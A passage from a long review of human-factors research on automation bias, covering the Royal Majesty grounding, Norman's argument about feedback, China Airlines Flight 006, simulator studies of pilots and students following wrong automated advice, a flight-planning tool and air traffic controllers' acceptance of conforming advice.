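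Before looking at either display, the operator should put the chance of failure at 0.1%. A normal reading on the first display lowers that only to 0.096%, so an officer who checked it every hour would have almost no more reason for confidence than one who never checked it. A normal reading on the second display lowers the chance of failure to about 0.002%.

Even on the better display, only about 9% of abnormal readings indicate a real failure, because healthy systems are so much more common that their occasional abnormal readings outnumber those from failures ten to one. The operator therefore needs a second source. If a second instrument is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, abnormal readings on both raise the chance of failure to about 91%. But if the second instrument uses the same inputs, as the position alarm did, its agreement may add no information about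 whether the system has failed.

### Norman's argument about automation

Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that poor feedback, rather than too much automation, was to blame for accidents. Automatic equipment could take over the work, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a human colleague would. Designers understandably left feedback out because the device works without it, and the operator needs it only when something unexpected happens.

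He asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to an autopilot, and another who hands it to the first officer. If the aircraft slowly becomes unbalanced, the autopilot corrects for it without alerting the captain. The first officer also corrects for it, but will probably mention that the aircraft needs more and more correction. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automatic in both cases, but the captain hears about the problem only in the second.

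He had a real case from a 1987 incident report to NASA. An autopilot had been compensating for a fuel leak that left an airliner about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The second officer noticed fuel falling in a tank that was not supposed to be in use. He didn't know why, but when he mentioned it, the captain looked around and saw that the control wheel had turned to the right.

Norman also describes a 1979 landing accident on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack, and did not answer the first officer's calls. But he rarely answered them anyway, so his silence, like the first display in the table, gave the first officer almost no information. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew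 members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

### China Airlines Flight 006

Norman's best-known example fits his argument less well. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles lost power in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet. According to Norman, the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet. The crew recovered control, and only two people were seriously injured.

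The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives a fuller account. The flight engineer saw that the engine was not responding to its throttle and soon told the captain that it had flamed out. As the aircraft lost speed, the crew tried to restart the engine, although they were well above the maximum altitude for a restart. The first officer looked up and saw that the aircraft had banked slightly to the right. The captain then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and the aircraft rolled further. The autopilot had been controlling roll without the rudder, which pilots normally use to counter uneven thrust.

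So the crew knew that the engine had failed, although Norman counts this among the cases where the crew were unaware of the developing problem. His account of the autopilot is better supported, since the aircraft was already banking before the captain disconnected it. The crew may not have realised how much the autopilot was correcting, or that it could no longer keep the wings level. But the NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Better feedback might not have been enough, because as the aircraft rolled, the first officer concluded that his own and the captain's attitude indicators had malfunctioned, even though all three indicators agreed and none showed a failure flag.

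Norman concedes that the information was technically available in all his cases. An autopilot moves the pilots' own controls, so the crew could have seen the wheel turn. He took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and again the second officer, who had read the incident report, didn't notice the wheel turning. A single informal trial proves little, but it suggests that people overlook a weak cue even when they know about it, so a designer can't assume a signal is adequate just because it is visible.

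In a later essay on automated cars, Norman summarised his argument differently, writing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there" because supervisors learn to be complacent. This is closer to the rival explanation, that operators stop looking. The Royal Majesty officers' GPS had worked well for over three years, which could have made them complacent, but their display would not have corrected them even when they did look. The two causes can't be separated in this accident, and experiments have not yet settled how much each contributes. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review of research on how people notice errors, describes error detection by supervisors of automation as understudied and leaves open whether a system's opacity prevents people from supervising it.

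### Whether more alarms would help

After the grounding, the NTSB recommended that critical alarms sound continuously until someone silences them. It judged that such an alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. But each added alarm also produces false warnings. In the worked example, even the better display gives about ten false warnings for every real one, and a ship's bridge or a cockpit has many instruments. The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had more alerts than they could use.

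Norman shared this objection. He called the overuse of alarms a good example of how not to inform people, because each instrument sounds its alarm at its own fixed threshold, regardless of the others. He wanted continual, unobtrusive feedback instead, like the talk of an experienced crew, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. The attempts he had seen gave either too little information or constant, annoying comments.

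The Royal Majesty's officers already had a routine for nuisance alarms. When the satellite signal faltered, they switched the autopilot to another mode before acknowledging the alarm, which kept the map steady until the signal returned. They might well have treated a louder alarm on the receiver the same way. A silent, steady label on the map reading "estimated" would have stood out more the longer it remained, because the usual interruptions lasted only minutes.

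Comparing the two receivers would also have caught the fault with few false alarms. The navigator expected GPS and Loran-C to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda and by about 500 metres near the American coast. An alarm set for a two-mile difference would not have sounded for those differences. The drift of half a mile an hour would have triggered it about four hours after the cable failed, more than a day before the ship reached the shoal.

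## Pilots and students who followed a wrong warning

The Royal Majesty's officers could not discover the mistake from their map, because the map repeated it. Psychologists have studied the opposite situation in simulators, where an automated aid gives wrong advice while correct readings are available on the same panel. Many participants did not check the advice against the readings and reject it, so having correct information on the display was not enough.

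### Engine emergencies in the simulator

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, reported a simulation in which crews used either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones to deal with a damaged engine. The automated monitoring indicated severe damage to one engine, while the ordinary instruments pointed to the other. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, write that 75% of pilots followed the electronic checklist and shut down the wrong engine, against 25% of those with the paper one. The abstract of the 1992 paper contains no percentages, and the 2026 paper doesn't give the number of pilots, so the figures are second-hand evidence of a large difference.

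In the 1992 paper, Mosier and her co-authors thought that crews would gather less information whenever a checklist procedure became more automatic, whether because a computer was involved or because they performed it from memory. A pilot completing a paper checklist has to look at the instruments to find out the state of an engine, but an electronic checklist that displays the state of the system removes that reason to look.

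*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports on pilots of computerised airliners who flew simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. One event was a false engine-fire warning. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots before the flights of five other indications of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. That choice may have been defensible, since an airliner can fly with one engine shut down and a real fire could destroy the aircraft. But the reminder should at least have led the pilots to look for the other indications first. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors.

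### A hundred events with and without an aid

People also miss things when they have no automation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, compared two groups of students on the same events to find out how much the aid contributed to these misses.

All 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button as they passed each marked point on the map. If one gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the button for that gauge, and if three did so together, a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. There were 100 events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

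Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events, gave a wrong directive on six others, and was right on the remaining 88. Skitka counts this as 94% reliability for announcements and 94% for directives. She told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they knew to believe the gauges and map if the aid disagreed.

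Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. Yet they gave more correct responses in total than the unaided students. The table breaks the totals down by what the aid did. Its "about 6" is the unaided group's total minus its correct responses to the other two kinds of event.

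| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid got nearly one in five of the ordinary events wrong, probably because the joystick task kept them busy. Students with the aid got correct prompts on these events and answered about 11 more of them correctly. On the 12 events where the aid failed, they answered about 6 fewer correctly, which left them with about 5 more correct responses overall. At these rates, the aid would stop improving the total score if it failed on about one event in five, though people might well rely less on an aid that failed so often.

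Aviation Today saw the difference on the error events as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But on Skitka's totals, removing the aid would have made performance worse. The total counts every event equally, which suits a button-pressing task but not a flight, where one missed event may matter more than all the others combined.

Skitka scored the six unannounced events leniently, counting any response, even a wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed. This may be why the unaided group did better on them (97%) than on ordinary events (82%). She scored both groups the same way, so the lenient scoring does not explain the gap between them.

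On average, these students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were right, when both figures were 94%. They found the task as hard as the other group did and said they tried as hard, and their tracking was no better. So they knew the aid was fallible but still did not check it often enough.

### Whether people stop searching or discount what they find

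Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. People may stop searching once the aid gives them an answer, which she calls short-circuited analysis. Or they may see the contrary reading but give it too little weight because they prefer the computer's answer, which she calls discounting. A designer needs to know which is right, because putting the evidence where people cannot overlook it should help those who stop searching but do little for those who see it and discount it.

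Skitka tested this with written scenarios in which nobody had to search for anything. In one, 70 students imagined piloting a twin-engine airliner after a loud bang. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges (50%, 80% or 90% for each) and in whether an airport was near or far away. She scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, so a group with no preference would average zero.

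The average score was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, and when the two were equal, students divided about evenly. There were some differences between students that the average doesn't show. The most common individual scores were +0.33 and −0.33, which a student would get by choosing the same source 12 times out of 18.

Two more scenarios concerned an overheating car (69 students) and an overheating nuclear reactor (61 students). The averages were −0.01 and 0.04, so students again showed no overall preference for the computer. But here one source indicated a problem and the other indicated that all was well, and students tended to act on the problem whichever source indicated it. They shut down the reactor on about 68% of choices when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges indicated a problem. The tendency was stronger when an overheating reactor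 could release radiation. In the car, students favoured stopping only if they were in a safe neighbourhood.

This preference for action may account for some of the errors in the earlier experiments. A fire warning calls for action, and Skitka's aid generally recommended pressing a button when the gauges implied pressing a different one or none. Some people may have followed the warning or the aid because they preferred acting to doing nothing, and would have done the same if a gauge had prompted them.

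Skitka concludes that commission errors come mainly from a failure to search, because the bias towards the computer disappeared when both sources were equally visible. The scenarios support this only in part, because they did more than remove the need to search. They also stated how reliable each source was, and the students had to show that they understood the conflict before choosing. Operators rarely have such reliability figures. Jovchevski and colleagues also mention earlier work by Skitka's group in which all the relevant data were easy to see. In that work, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a recommendation that the data contradicted.

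*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives more direct evidence, because its software recorded which readings people opened. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while doing two other tasks. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each click showed the reading for ten seconds.

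In the first experiment, 18 students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven had not opened all the readings needed to check it, but the other 11 had. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading when it contradicted the aid. Students who opened contradictory readings and still accepted the diagnosis spent no longer on them than usual, as if they had noticed no conflict.

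In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as each of the 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the student was asked what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked every necessary reading. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked.

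Jovchevski and colleagues, who are interested in the ethics of these errors, distinguish weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they associate with negligence, a person does not consult the contrary evidence. In the strong form, which they associate with deference to the machine, the person is aware of that evidence and follows the aid anyway. The four students who looked at the evidence without taking it in do not fit neatly into either category.

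They do fit the account Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave two years earlier in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Researchers had studied complacency (poor monitoring of a system that usually works) separately from automation bias, which they regarded as a flaw in decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In their account, the strength of the effect depends on the person, the situation and the system together, and both experts and novices are susceptible. In the second experiment, attention explains ten of the eleven errors.

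However, competing tasks are unlikely to be the whole cause. People with nothing else to do can still stop looking once an answer is on the screen. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even when people had only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace with a computer's help.

### Remembering evidence that was never there

When the pilots in the 1998 study described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that had been absent but that they would have expected, such as the signs of an engine fire that Mosier mentions. Three of the four students who could not report what they had seen made a similar error. They said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have confirmed the aid's wrong diagnosis, but the log showed that they had opened the reading and that it was far below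 standard.

Both the pilots and the students remembered what would have been there if the aid had been right. They probably accepted the diagnosis and filled in the details from what they knew usually goes with it. It is less clear whether their expectations affected what they saw when they looked, or whether they reconstructed the reading when someone asked about it. The students answered questions immediately after their decision, so they had little time to forget.

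An operator with a false memory of this kind believes the check has been done and sees no reason to look again. Such memories also make testimony after an accident less useful. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty may have been lying to protect himself when he testified that he had compared the two receivers, but he could also have sincerely remembered the result he expected.

### Second crew members, prompts, training and accountability

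Skitka tried several remedies in an experiment with 144 students, using the same flight task. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with the second person helping to monitor the displays. The pairs did no better than the individuals, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also concluded in their published account of the study. However, the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test a crew member who only monitored. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. The errors also persisted in a parallel NASA study of professional pilots, but all the pilots flew in pairs, so the study could not measure the effect of adding a second pilot.

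Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive, but it made no difference. Because the word appeared whether the directive was right or wrong, people couldn't use it to decide which ones to check, and they could soon learn to ignore it.

Training somewhat reduced how often people followed wrong directives. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's directives and another that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 wrong directives respectively, and only the third did significantly better than the others. Even that group followed 43% of the wrong directives, and no version of the training reduced omission errors. These results are consistent with the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's review that training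 and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Seeing the aid fail appears to prepare people for a wrong diagnosis better than being told that it can fail. Manzey and colleagues gave half the students in their second experiment a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid was wrong again at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted its diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 for whom this was the first failure. The early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but students did not check less as their trust returned. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. This result covers only about two hours, while an operator may work with a reliable system for years after seeing it fail in training.

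Accountability is harder to use as a remedy. In the 1998 study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported the same pattern for both students and pilots. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). These links between what people felt and what they did are only associations. Careful people may both feel more responsible and check more, and students who had relied on the aid may have recognised it only when they filled in the questionnaire afterwards. Airline captains are already accountable for their flights, so a reminder from a manager probably adds little.

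### From available evidence to evidence used

The error rates in these experiments should not be applied to real work. Skitka's students followed about 65% of wrong directives after two five-minute practice runs. Manzey's students had two practice sessions on earlier days, and about 20% of those in the second experiment accepted the first wrong diagnosis they received. Students have no career or passengers at stake, and simulated failures come far more often than real ones. But airline pilots made these errors too, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong computer suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

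Correct readings were available in all of Skitka's and Manzey's simulator tasks, and people knew how to use them. Transparency therefore requires more than making evidence available. Operators also have to look for it at the right moment and understand what it means, and most of the errors that Manzey and colleagues traced happened at one of those two steps. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey found that bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. That is a reason to be careful with recommendations, but not to abandon them, given Skitka's totals.

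None of these studies tests the fuller form of the argument, in which the operator can trace why the aid gave its advice. Skitka's aid gave directives and Manzey's gave diagnoses, and the operator had to work out which readings were relevant. If an aid named the reading behind its advice, the operator could check that reading against the gauge. But operators might glance at the text without taking it in, so the designer would have to make any contradiction between the stated reading and the gauge stand out before the operator acts.

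## A flight-planning program that advised beyond its knowledge

In Skitka's and Manzey's experiments, the researchers made the aid err, and readings on the same system contradicted it. An aid can also be wrong because its designers left something out. Its advice then follows correctly from its data, and the operator can reject it only by thinking of what is missing.

### The machine expert and its human filter

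In *Cognitive Technologies*, an article from the mid-1980s, David Woods criticised how engineers were designing expert systems, programs meant to solve problems as a human specialist would. In a typical session, the program asks for data, the user gathers them, and the program gives its solution, perhaps with a justification. The user then accepts or overrides the solution. The user therefore has to both collect the program's data and filter out its bad answers, with little help in the filtering.

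Woods quotes a description of a program that lays out integrated circuits. It does nearly the whole job but leaves five wires unconnected for an engineer to finish. The engineer doesn't know why the program put the parts where it did, so he has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

Woods also saw a double bind for the user, who is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the program's solution. People who refer a problem to a human specialist, by contrast, generally hand over both the authority and the responsibility. If wrongly overriding the program would have serious consequences, the user may never override it. Other users may protect themselves by always finding a reason to reject its answers.

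Developers at the time treated users' reluctance to accept a program's answers as separate from the quality of those answers. One proposal was to let doctors enter facts they considered important even if the program did not use them. This would have given doctors good reason to believe, wrongly, that the advice took those facts into account. Woods also met commercial developers who were uneasy about programs explaining their answers, because a competitor could learn a program's rules from a series of explanations. Others feared that staff who learned from good explanations would leave for another company.

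He suggested measuring how well people can tell the program's right answers from its wrong ones separately from how much evidence they need before they accept an answer. Efforts to increase acceptance may change only how much evidence people need. Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

He criticized a hypothetical system and left readers to judge how many real ones resembled it. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied a real one, which guided technicians through finding faults in an electromechanical device. Cases often didn't go as the designers had expected. The fault might be outside the program's competence, an instruction might be too vague, or the technician might have to recover from an earlier mistake. Technicians who formed their own idea of the fault and used it to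 steer the session coped better than those who passively carried out instructions. The active technicians may have known more to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that a passive person would do better by becoming active.

### Thirty pilots and three versions of a planning tool

Woods asked whether a program that offers its own solution would lead people to consider more alternatives or fewer. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. En-route planning means changing the route of an aircraft that is already in the air, for example to avoid a storm. The pilots used an experimental tool that mapped the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and calculated the time and fuel for each route.

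Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on a series of navigation points, and the program filled in details such as altitudes and fuel. In the constraints version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also suggested a route at the start of each case, chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and precipitation. Every pilot had access to the same weather data.

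The program calculated routes as if the forecast were certain, so it counted a route that just missed a storm's predicted position as clear. Professional pilots know that storms can grow or move in ways the forecast did not predict, and that flying further to leave a margin may be worthwhile.

This mattered most on a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000 feet. When asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, the program suggested going east, between two severe storms that might grow and merge. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation, it suggested a western route, which the researchers considered much better. The automatic version displayed the eastern route first.

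The table shows how many pilots out of ten made the choice that the program favoured in each of the four cases.

| Flight | Choice counted | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | The program's northern route, passing close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm, with better winds | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | The poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
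| Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm, the shorter way | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is true of the San Antonio flight, where four pilots using the automatic version accepted the poor plan, compared with one using the sketching version. Even if the two versions had been equally likely to lead pilots east, at least four of those five pilots would have been in the automatic group about 15% of the time by chance.

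The Portland flight provides stronger evidence of the program's influence, because the differences between versions were far too large to be due to chance. However, all the routes pilots chose there were reasonable, so the case shows that the suggestions changed decisions but not that they did harm.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help to plan and amend flights. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) reported both experiments in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's own assessment can significantly influence how that person sees the situation and judges the alternatives, and that a poor recommendation can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision. The larger study makes it less likely that the San Antonio result was due to chance differences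 between the groups.

### How the first route changes the check

On the Portland flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but most of those in the sketching group stayed further from it. After passing one navigation point, they had to decide whether to turn south towards their destination or continue east for another leg. They zoomed in on the map, where they could see that the shorter path passed close to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north.

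Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other two versions looked at the program's finished route on the national map and decided it was fine. Nearly all the pilots in every group had opened the weather radar and seen the storm. But the sketching pilots looked at the storm while choosing the next leg, whereas the others were checking whether a complete route was acceptable, which gave them no reason to examine the one place where the margin was thin.

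On the San Antonio flight, by contrast, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one general direction in detail, compared with five of the ten who sketched. This comparison probably overstates how widely the automatic group searched, because one route was already on their screens and they had to add only one more. Still, most of them kept searching after the program gave its answer, whereas Skitka's main explanation for people following wrong advice was that they stop searching.

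Several of these pilots produced a western route but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They went back to the program's suggested route without considering what the storms on either side of it might do. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. A pilot with the constraints version found turbulence on a similar western route, but he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it and eventually flew west.

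The pilots who gave up on the western route judged both routes by forecast turbulence, and the program had selected the eastern route because it had none. They did not check whether the eastern route would still be safe if the forecast was wrong, which it would not have been. Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. These pilots looked for alternatives and found a better one, but they compared the two routes by the program's criterion.

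People can make the same mistake without advice. The one sketching pilot who took the eastern route built it leg by leg, choosing each point by whether a storm was nearby. He never compared the whole eastern route with the western one, and he too said afterwards that west was better. The automatic version added a ready-made route to fall back on once a pilot had found a fault with the alternative.

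Designers often keep a person in charge as a safeguard against brittleness, but a safeguard is weak if it depends on what it checks, as the Royal Majesty's position alarm did. When pilots planned the San Antonio flight without suggestions, one in ten chose the eastern route. The automatic version suggested that route, and if the pilots using it had judged the suggestion independently, roughly one in ten should have flown it. Four in ten did, though the numbers are small.

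Removing the suggestions would have made other decisions worse. On the Oakland flight, four of the ten sketching pilots went south of the storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had not opened the wind display. On the San Antonio flight, another sketching pilot went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. A program can quickly search the possible routes, which are too many for a person to check.

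### Advice first, critique afterwards, or tools for exploring

Designers can keep the program's calculating power and change when and how it gives its answer. If it gives advice first, Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best route on each side of a storm instead of a single route. The pilot would have to choose between them and might look more closely at the weather. They also suggest that the program warn the pilot about routes too close to a developing storm, or not offer them. They did not test these ideas. They caution that people might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one, or not notice that a suggested route is poor.

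A critiquing system reverses the order. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes programs that wait for the user to propose a decision, then point out risks and suggest improvements or alternatives. The user has already studied the evidence and reached an answer without the program's influence. If the program then raises an objection, the user can compare it with their own reasoning.

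Medical technologists have used such a program to identify antibodies in patients' blood, which hospitals need to know to choose compatible blood for a transfusion. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1996) studied the mistakes that technologists make in this task and compared expert systems for reducing them. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who had a critiquing system with technologists who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critiquing system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses. If the system had made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance less than five times in a million (p < 0.000005).

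That is good evidence that the critiquing system reduced errors, though the probability doesn't measure how many it prevented. But the comparison doesn't show that the order of work was responsible. The same technologists might also have made fewer errors than those without support if the program had given them its answer at the start, at least on cases it handled well. To test the order, researchers would need to give two groups the same program, with the same gaps in its knowledge, and include cases where it is wrong. One group would get its advice first, and the other would get a critique afterwards.

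A critique also has the same blind spots as the program that produces it. If the flight-planning tool had reviewed pilots' plans using the same weather model, it would have flagged turbulence on the western route and nothing on the eastern one. Some pilots might have taken the lack of a warning as approval, or changed a good plan because of a warning. But a pilot who had first chosen the western route because he distrusted the forecast would at least have known his reason for choosing it.

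Tools for exploring calculate the consequences of each option and leave the solution to the user. Woods favoured such tools, including graphic displays and programs that answer questions about what an action would do and what side effects it would have. He drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of people seeking advice from human experts on computers. In unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought about them and gave an answer with little indication of how he had reached it. The adviser usually solved a problem, but often a narrower one than the user had. In better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

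The sketching version let pilots explore routes, but they took less efficient ones and sometimes overlooked important data. Drawing routes also takes time, and a crew close to a storm may not have much. The evidence supports making people do enough of the planning to face the important choices themselves, as the sketching pilots did on the Portland flight, but it doesn't favour making them do all of it.

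### Whether a stated rationale would have revealed the gap

According to the argument for transparency, pilots would have rejected the eastern route more often if they could have traced the program's reasoning. When the researchers read out each case to the pilots with the automatic version, they gave a short, accurate account of that reasoning, saying that the suggestion was "based on constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation". Four out of ten still flew the poor route.

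A fuller rationale could have listed the forecast used for each leg and the routes the program had rejected. It would have left out the chance that the forecast was wrong, because the program did not account for it. A pilot would have to compare the explanation with his own list of relevant factors to notice the omission. The sketching group showed on the Portland flight that these pilots had the necessary knowledge. An explanation might have prompted them to use it, but it could equally have kept their attention on the factors it listed.

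Designers can do better by stating the assumption itself, for example that the route is clear only if every storm develops exactly as forecast. But they can state only the assumptions they know about. Smith and colleagues write that a program can be brittle because its designers failed to foresee a situation, deliberately simplified the problem to save time or money, misjudged how the program would behave, or made a mistake in building it. Designers can warn users of a deliberate simplification, but they can hardly describe a situation they never imagined or an error they have not found.

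Even a known simplification is easy to overlook in a particular case. Layton and colleagues knew that their program treated forecasts as certain, and they chose the San Antonio flight to expose this. They still did not foresee that it would affect the Portland flight, and admitted that they had neglected the uncertainty much as the pilots with the automatic version did. If the designers overlooked the problem despite knowing about it, a general warning would probably do little for a busy pilot. Like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, the warning would also appear whether the advice was good or bad.

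A warning about the particular route, such as its distance from the nearest severe storm, would be more useful. The program could calculate that distance even if it couldn't judge how likely the storm was to move, and the pilot could make that judgment. On the Albuquerque flight, pilots made a similar judgment from information they already had. The tool gave the time and fuel for each route, and the forecast showed the storm moving slowly north-east. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but it broke the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of a storm. A third of the pilots chose the southern route, and Layton and colleagues considered both choices reasonable.

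These remedies all depend on an operator who knows the work well enough to notice what the program has left out. Woods doubted that people would keep that knowledge if a program solved their problems for them, because they gain it largely by solving problems themselves. The pilots in this experiment had learned to plan around storms without such a tool, so they may have done better than pilots who have always had one would.

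## Air traffic controllers and advice that matches their own method

The flight-planning program ranked routes without the safety margin that experienced pilots like to leave. Designers could instead build an aid that solves problems the way its operator does, so its advice seldom surprises the operator and needs little explanation. Researchers call this match "conformance" and have studied it mostly in air traffic control. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) write in *Solution Space Path Planning* that few of the many tools developed for controllers have reached real operations, because controllers have been slow to accept them.

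An en-route controller guides aircraft through a sector, a block of airspace between airports. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other with less than 1,000 feet between their altitudes. The controller can change the heading, altitude or speed of either aircraft, so there are usually several safe solutions, and controllers prefer different ones. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) covers studies in which controllers mostly changed headings and others in which they mostly changed altitudes.

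### Replays presented as automation

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst wanted to know whether controllers would accept a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so they simulated one with recordings. The experiment was part of MUFASA, a European project, and Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), describes it in detail.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en-route positions, three were finishing their en-route training and one worked in a tower. In the first week they solved 16 two-minute traffic scenarios without advice. The 16 were made by showing four scenarios in four rotations each, with different names for the entry and exit points. Each scenario had one planned conflict between two aircraft, which the controllers could solve by changing heading or speed but not altitude.

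In the fourth week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. It proposed a solution to the planned conflict, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject the proposal. Half of the proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions. The rest came from a colleague who had solved the same scenario differently, for instance by moving the other aircraft or turning an aircraft in the opposite direction. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

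| Measure | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average agreement (standardised, overall average 0) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Average time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The difference in acceptance was statistically significant (p = 0.005). But heavier traffic had almost as large an effect, with controllers accepting 74.6% of proposals in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate the advice under time pressure, so a high acceptance rate can reflect haste as well as approval.

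The experiment also couldn't show whether matching advice helps people catch errors, because every proposal would have solved the conflict, and the researchers told the controllers so. It measured which of two workable solutions the controllers preferred.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 (25%) of the 256 proposals that were based on their own solutions. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, lists 61 rejections. The thesis describes 16 proposals for each controller, but its totals imply 32.

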